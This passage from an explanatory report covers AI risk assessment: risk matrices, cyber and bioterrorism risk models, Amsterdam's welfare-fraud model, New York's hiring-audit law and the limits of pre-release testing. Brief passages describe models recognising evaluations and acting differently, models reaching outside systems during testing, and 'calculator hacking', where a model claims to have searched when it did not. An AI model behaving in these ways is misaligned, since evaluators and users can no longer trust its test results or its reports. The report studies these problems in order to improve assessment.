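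Most studies use deaths or money as the common scale, and neither measures discrimination well. Researchers can put a price on the wages a nurse loses when she is rejected for having raised children, but not on the unfairness of the rejection. Ziosi and colleagues list discrimination and human rights harms among the risks that are hard to estimate clearly, even in words.

Expected harm is also the same for 2,000 deaths every year as for a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an epidemic that kills two million people. A government might reasonably fear the epidemic more, because its hospitals could cope with 2,000 extra deaths but not with two million at once. A probability distribution shows this difference because it gives the likelihood of each level of harm. The EU's Code of Practice accepts a distribution, but it also allows a developer to give a score such as "moderate" or "critical",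 or to use a risk matrix.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

A risk matrix is a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The assessor places each risk in a cell, which gives it a rating, often as a traffic-light colour. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people praise the method when they have little or no data because it is simple and easy to understand.

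Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a company calls a risk likely if its yearly probability is at least 50 per cent, and severe if it would cost at least $50 million. Its matrix rates a risk high if it is both likely and severe, medium if it is only one of these, and low if it is neither. A 40 per cent chance of losing $40 million then rates low and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1 million rates medium, although the expected loss is $16 million for the first and $500,000 for the second.

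| Risk | Yearly probability | Cost | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | 70% | $5 million | Medium | $3.5 million |
| Data leak | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
| Factory shutdown | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| Network failure | 30% | $45 million | Low | $13.5 million |

A manager who followed these ratings would deal with the two smallest risks first. Tossing a coin would work better, because it would get about half of the comparisons between a medium and a low risk right, while the matrix gets all four wrong.

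Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that a risk matrix can perform worse than a random ranking when the more likely risks do less harm. AI risks probably follow this pattern, since small frauds happen every day and catastrophes are rare.

Bands also hide differences in size. If the top band is "over $1 billion", a loss of $2 billion and a loss of $2 trillion go in the same cell. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against ranking threats in words alone, partly for this reason. Narrower bands would reduce both problems, but the assessor would need better figures to use them, and people usually choose a matrix because they lack figures.

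### Breaking the path into steps

Nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of data, because serious reactor accidents were too rare to estimate their probability from past cases. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which divided such accidents into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the results. Jackson and colleagues call the study the first large-scale use of this method for a complex engineered system.

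A risk model, which is a calculation of risk and not an AI model, does the same for AI. In an invented case, criminals try to shut down power companies 40 times a year. Each time, they have to break into a network, spread through it and disable the equipment. Without AI, 20 per cent of attempts get through the first step, 25 per cent of those get through the second, and 20 per cent of those get through the third, so 1 per cent succeed overall (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2). A new AI model raises the three rates to 30, 40 and 25 per cent, and the overall rate to 3 per cent. Each successful attack costs $500 million.

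| | Attempts | Success rate | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 40 | 1% | $200 million |
| With the model | 40 | 3% | $600 million |
| Added by the model | | | $400 million |

If the assessors know only that the success rate with the model lies between 1 and 10 per cent, the added loss could be anything from zero to $1.8 billion a year. The number of attempts may change too, because easier attacks could attract more criminals. If attempts doubled to 80 and 3 per cent of them succeeded, the added loss would be $1 billion a year.

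Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90 per cent of the time, while the rest succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives a 25 per cent chance of completing both. The true figure is 41 per cent, because most of those who reach the second step are skilled.

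AI models create the same problem, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent. Correcting this takes a lot of work, because a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related. The EU's Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what qualifies.

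### Estimates for cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. They made these estimates first for a world without useful AI, then for attackers with AI that could solve particular tasks in two hacking tests.

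Even the figures without AI were hard to find, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms, which alone required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts.

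The human experts disagreed most about quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage. They disagreed more about these as the tasks the AI could solve became harder. One expert gave an estimate only a third of the baseline for a world without AI, and had apparently ignored that baseline.

Both groups made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the team could compare their answers. Claude's probability estimates were on average within 6 per cent of the human ones, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

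With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the method: Claude's ranges were often much narrower than those in the original figures. They advise against using the exact results for decisions.

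Using an AI model to estimate how dangerous AI models are is also circular. Jackson and colleagues consider this a significant concern, especially as models get better at detecting when they are being evaluated. The general approach, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is meant to cover all four risks named in the EU's Code, but the most extensive tests so far have been on cyberattacks.

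### Estimates for biological attacks

Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out. Experts have to imagine attacks that have never happened. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, concentrated on one path, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He combined six estimates:

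- how many people have various levels of education
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share would get past the police and other safeguards
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would start an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

He then supposed that, with AI, 11 per cent of science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza, up from 1 per cent, and that AI also helped them plan an attack. The brackets show his 90 per cent ranges.

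| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the technical work | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because Righetti estimates that the newly capable graduates are much less likely to attempt an attack than the biologists with doctorates who could already carry one out.

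Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work and made their own estimates. For several inputs, one reviewer's highest plausible value was below another's lowest. The group's median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, close to Righetti's figures. This agreement is fairly weak support for his estimate because the reviewers had read his draft before they answered. Their uncertainty also grew at each step, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

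A larger survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

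Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical work, overestimating how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, compared with 12 per cent of those with only the internet. In fact, 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed them (about four people), compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet (about five). The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 40 and 30 per cent.

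The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer ones can do. Its result also differs sharply from that of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without it. A risk model would show a large effect from AI if it used the computer tasks and none if it used the laboratory trial.

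Before the trial, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. Among those who answered again after learning the result, the median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The spread narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved towards the group.

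Surveys that define harm more broadly produce much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent. They are not independent, so the real figure could be much lower, but experts who judge each risk separately may not notice the combined chance their answers imply.

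Nobody can yet check the estimates of catastrophe against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues contrast them with models of flood risk, which insurers can compare with records of past floods.

### Added to what?

Estimates of added risk need a baseline, meaning the situation without the new model. In the power company example, the baseline was a world without useful AI. Suppose instead that a rival's model is already on sale and has raised the attackers' success rate to 2.8 per cent. The new model then adds only 0.2 percentage points, or $40 million a year instead of $400 million, even though its capabilities are the same.

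The $40 million is a fair estimate of the loss a company would prevent by withholding its model while the rival's stayed on sale. But comparing each new model only with those already available can hide a large increase over several releases. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add up to $100 million in expected loss by this comparison. Five successive releases that each raised the success rate by 0.4 points would add $80 million each and all pass, but together they would add $400 million. Stelling and colleagues found comparisons with competitors in several safety frameworks, and these could allow the same kind of buildup.

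A baseline without AI avoids this problem but is becoming harder to measure. Murray and colleagues relied mostly on data from before criminals widely used AI, and those data are becoming outdated. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI becomes part of ordinary tools, there will be no reliable record of what attackers can do without it. Researchers may then have to run more trials like the one with the novices, in which one group works without AI.

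### Thresholds in place of risk

Because the estimates are so uncertain, laws and companies mostly use thresholds for training compute or capability, which are easier to measure but are not direct measures of risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows how much risk can vary when capability stays the same. The median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their models' safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to work out how much they reduce the risk or whether they are enough. Murray and colleagues see this as a basic weakness of current practice.

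Risk estimates could still help companies decide where to set capability thresholds. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value based on US government guidance, that comes to about $100 billion, which he says meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer that accepted his figures could set its threshold below a ten-point rise in graduates' success and test each model against it without repeating the calculation.

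*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when the evidence is uncertain, so that people can tell when they are nearing one. It proposes Bayesian networks, maps of linked probabilities that assessors can update as new evidence arrives. Someone would still have to decide what probability is too high.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can measure the chances, and uncertainty, where they can't. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of bottles will burst and can treat the loss as a cost of production. Someone who starts a new kind of business has no similar cases to count.

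The nurse-ranking program mostly involves risk in Knight's sense, while the chance that someone will try to start an epidemic is much closer to uncertainty. Righetti assumes that about 3 in 10 million biologists with doctorates would try in a given year, and he lists this rate among the inputs with the weakest evidence.

Knight's distinction suggests that assessors should avoid giving a number under real uncertainty, because readers may mistake it for a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A developer could also exploit the uncertainty. In the power company example, the developer could assume a success rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3, which would cut the added loss from $400 million to $100 million, and nobody would have the data to prove the lower rate wrong.

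But a company that refuses to give a number still has to decide whether to release its model. If its managers agree that the risk is "low", one may mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific figures lets experts find where they disagree and improve the estimates together. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator successfully uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of power plants. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, since nuclear engineers can usually say in advance how a plant might fail.

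How useful a rough number is depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different figures for the damage and still rank the same safeguard as best. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves the number of attacks on power companies. It would save $100 million if 1 per cent of attempts succeeded and $1 billion if 10 per cent did, so it would be worth the money anywhere in that range. A legal limit of $500 million in added loss would be much harder to apply. The AI model would pass if the success rate was 3 per cent and fail if it was 4 per cent, and the evidence could not show which figure was right.

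## What happened when decision systems were assessed?

Assessors of decision systems can compare their predictions with what happens later, which nobody can yet do for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. Amsterdam tested a model for screening welfare applications and corrected a bias against migrants. When the city used the model on real applicants, it found a different bias and abandoned the model. New York City has enforced a law on bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, but few employers publish an audit, and the city's own checks missed most of the problems that state auditors later found.

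### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the caseworker's initial review. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. They also wanted to avoid a repeat of the child care benefits scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm to profile parents and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud.

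Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair model for assessing welfare applications, drawing on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudices of the investigators.

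The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its comments led the city to drop several variables, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the project.

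### One bias removed, another found

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and early 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It also measured the caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before adopting a model.

The data scientists reweighted the training data to correct the bias against migrants. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

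The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023. The errors at each stage appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in the joint investigation:

| Stage | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (by 14%); non-Dutch nationals (by 30%); non-Western nationals (almost twice as often as Western) |
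| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%); Dutch nationals |

The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and those it flagged were hardly more likely to need investigation.

The city could have foreseen part of this. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare, so the model was trained on a far higher share of suspicious cases than it would process in use. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess flagging.

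The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the women and 80 of the men. Women would then be about 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but with numbers that small, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 per cent less likely to 62 per cent more likely. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year of testing.

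Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The assessment limited the damage because the city found the problem within months, whereas the problem with the child care benefits took years to find. But officials could not learn from it which groups the model would disadvantage in live use. It also covered only the groups they had thought of, and the city had never looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often, and that reweighting had widened the gap for full-time parents.

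Women gained little from the decision because the city went back to its caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women more often, according to the city's own analysis. The city has postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases several times.

### When a model meets new people

Smart Check went wrong with new applicants in the same city, and a model sold to hundreds of organisations can have this problem at every one of them. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

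The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and the 76 to 83 per cent Epic had reported. At an alarm threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. The Michigan figures therefore describe an older version, but Epic's new advice implies that the model's accuracy depends on the hospital where it is used.

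TheReliability of a model's alarms depends on how common the condition is, even if the model works equally well everywhere. About 7 per cent of the Michigan hospital stays involved sepsis, and 12 per cent of the alarms were correct. If 20 per cent of stays involved sepsis, a model that caught the same share of cases and raised false alarms at the same rate would be right about a third of the time. A deployer therefore needs a test on its own patients or applicants. The fundamental rights assessment that the EU will require from some deployers does not include one.

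### Why one model can be both fair and unfair

Amsterdam's officials had to choose a measure of fairness before they could test for bias, and a different choice could have reversed the result. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
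| Share flagged among people who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. On the fourth, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because investigators more often found nothing when they followed up flags on Dutch applicants.

This kind of conflict is unavoidable when a model makes mistakes and one group has more real problems than the other. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 applicants, with serious errors in 200 applications from the first group and 500 from the second. In both groups, the model catches 80 per cent of the errors, and one in five of its flags is wrong.

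In the first group it flags 160 people rightly and 40 wrongly. In the second it flags 400 rightly and 100 wrongly. In both groups 20 per cent of flags are wrong, but the risk that someone with a correct application is flagged is 5 per cent in the first group (40 in 800) and 20 per cent in the second (100 in 500). If the city cut the second group's wrong flags to 25, that risk would be 5 per cent in both groups. But then only 6 per cent of flags in the second group would be wrong, compared with 20 per cent in the first, so a flag would give investigators much better grounds for suspicion in the second group.

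More data would not remove the conflict. In Amsterdam's test data, the four measures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others needed investigation. But nobody could be sure how the groups really differed, because city staff had decided which applications needed investigation, and the city admitted that these judgments were subjective.

### New York's impact ratio

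New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the measure for employers. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public, and candidates have received notice. An independent auditor must compare people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

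The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

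Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Because the sample is small, the ratio is uncertain. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/24 − 1/80 + 1/40 − 1/100), or about 0.21, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.50 to 1.13. The tool could be selecting women at half the rate of men or slightly more often than men. If the ratio stayed at 0.75, the auditor would need about 7,300 applicants for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

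A program can also have a good ratio despite a serious fault. Suppose the nurse-ranking program selects 40 per cent of applicants without a career gap and 20 per cent of those with one, and that 15 per cent of the women and 3 per cent of the men have gaps. It then selects 37 per cent of all women and 39.4 per cent of all men. The program passes easily with a ratio of 0.94, even though it halves the chances of nurses who stopped work to raise children.

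Pooling can even reverse the result. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance seems to merge different jobs into one calculation. An invented example shows the danger:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 135 of 300 (45%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.75 |
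| Job B | 15 of 100 (15%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.25 |

The tool disadvantages women in both jobs, but it appears to favour them when the figures are combined, because most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

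Employers with missing reports did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not.

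Some employers probably withheld their audits. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. Their lawyers may well have advised this, because the largest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a much more expensive discrimination case.

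This would also explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits, collected over a longer search, and 53 per cent of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the figures rested on weak evidence. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 20 people whose sex the employer didn't know. If all 20 were women, the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 if the tool rejected them all, or rise to 1.10 if it selected them all. By this worst-case calculation, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data were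 assumed to resemble the others, the share was 28 per cent.

The law also allows invented test data when an employer has too little real data. At least one audit used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how the tool treats applicants.

### What the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department.

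All 32 companies reviewed had published an audit, so the review could not show how many others should have published one. The department saw no evidence of widespread violations. It said limited resources forced it to rely on complaints, but rejected applicants can seldom tell that a tool was biased.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, reports that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations when no one had complained, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

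Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose priorities include algorithmic decisions.

### Do assessments change decisions?

Assessments, and the laws that require them, sometimes have practical effects. Amsterdam dropped variables from its model after the Participation Council objected, and dropped the model itself after the pilot. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. In Canada, a document published alongside one of the government's questionnaires helped lawyers learn how officials sorted work permit applications.

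There is at least as much evidence of paperwork without consequences. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. City & State (2026) reports that, according to the Comptroller, some of New York City's risk assessments of its own AI systems were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used. Many organisations have not even produced the paperwork. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

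Amsterdam and New York differed mainly in what followed a bad result. Amsterdam's officials judged the pilot on bias and usefulness, and a politician who would have to defend the model in public had the power to cancel it. In New York, nobody has to stop using a tool because of a low ratio, and an employer that publishes one takes a legal risk that a competitor that publishes nothing avoids. Amsterdam may be an unusually good case, since a city willing to give journalists its code is probably more careful than most.

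Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, changes employers' incentive to test for bias. It requires notices but not bias audits, and courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Careful testing could therefore help an employer in court, though one that expects bad results can still choose not to test.

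Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot find out, because they cannot tell which employers use the tools.

Even a serious assessment usually starts after someone has decided what the system is for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, acknowledged that the city had used every recommended tool, but he still thought the project was a bad idea. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

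## Why do tests miss what frontier models do later?

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of a practical size. Tests miss others because test conditions differ from later use. The testers may give the model less computing time than an attacker would, a customer may retrain it, or the model may recognise the test and behave differently. These gaps weaken everything that relies on test results, including capability thresholds and the risk models described earlier. Harm can also occur before deployment, since in 2026 several models reached real outside systems while organisations were still testing them.

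### Failures too rare to see

Suppose the San Francisco company runs 10,000 test conversations with its model and none goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with the model, it could still fail about 30,000 times a day.

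| Test conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Thirty thousand rude answers a day might be tolerable, but not that many accurate answers about growing a dangerous virus. The test in the last row would take as many conversations as three days of worldwide use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The simulation would have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, yet at 100 million conversations a day the failure would happen about ten times daily.

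Testers can learn more from a small sample by measuring near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability, however small, that each prompt produces a harmful answer. It then tracks how the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows, and extends the trend. When the researchers used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts can help spot a problem early, but a forecast of 100 failures could still mean anything from 10 to 1,000.

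### When use differs from the test

The limit of 3 in 10,000 holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of the conversations people will later have. Suppose all 10,000 test conversations were in English, but 5 per cent of real conversations are in languages in which the model fails once in 50 times. Those languages alone add 0.05 × 0.02, or 10 failures in 10,000 conversations. That is 100,000 failures a day, more than three times the supposed limit.

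Forecasts from near misses have the same weakness. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if a model's scores on common inputs are only weakly related to its scores on rare ones, nobody who sees only the common inputs can predict its scores on the rare ones.

Williams and colleagues tried to make the test resemble real use. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and compared these rates with the rates after release.

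The method was fairly good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among kinds whose rate changed by at least half, it was right 84 per cent of the time. On the kinds where the two could be compared, it was right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

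The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Changes in what users asked mattered much less. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

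This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation. But the releases were all similar models that people used in similar ways. If the company's next model could control laboratory robots for the first time, there would be no old conversations of that kind to replay.

### Too little effort in the test

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out everything a model can do. Testers can fall short simply by stopping the model too soon. Models work through long tasks by producing tokens, and most tests limit how many tokens a model may use.

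The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, measured how raising the token limit affects test results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. The models could use 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens and submit new answers after a failure.

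Raising the token limit had a large effect on hacking tests. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the most advanced models, that length rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped at 2.5 million would have reported that its model couldn't complete the attack.

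Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, which makes safety margins based on past models unreliable. For example, the eight-point margin in the San Francisco company's virus test was based on earlier releases, and it would be too small if the new model gained 15 points from a larger token budget.

More computing doesn't help on every task. On a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. In the hacking tests, the testers also told the model when it had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because hackers usually know when they have got in. Someone growing a virus may wait days to learn whether a step worked, so a larger token budget might help less with that kind of work.

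### Tools and training added later

Customers rarely use a model exactly as its developer tested it. They connect it to databases, divide its work into steps or train it further on their own data. Ziosi and colleagues think methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on its instructions, tools and the systems around it.

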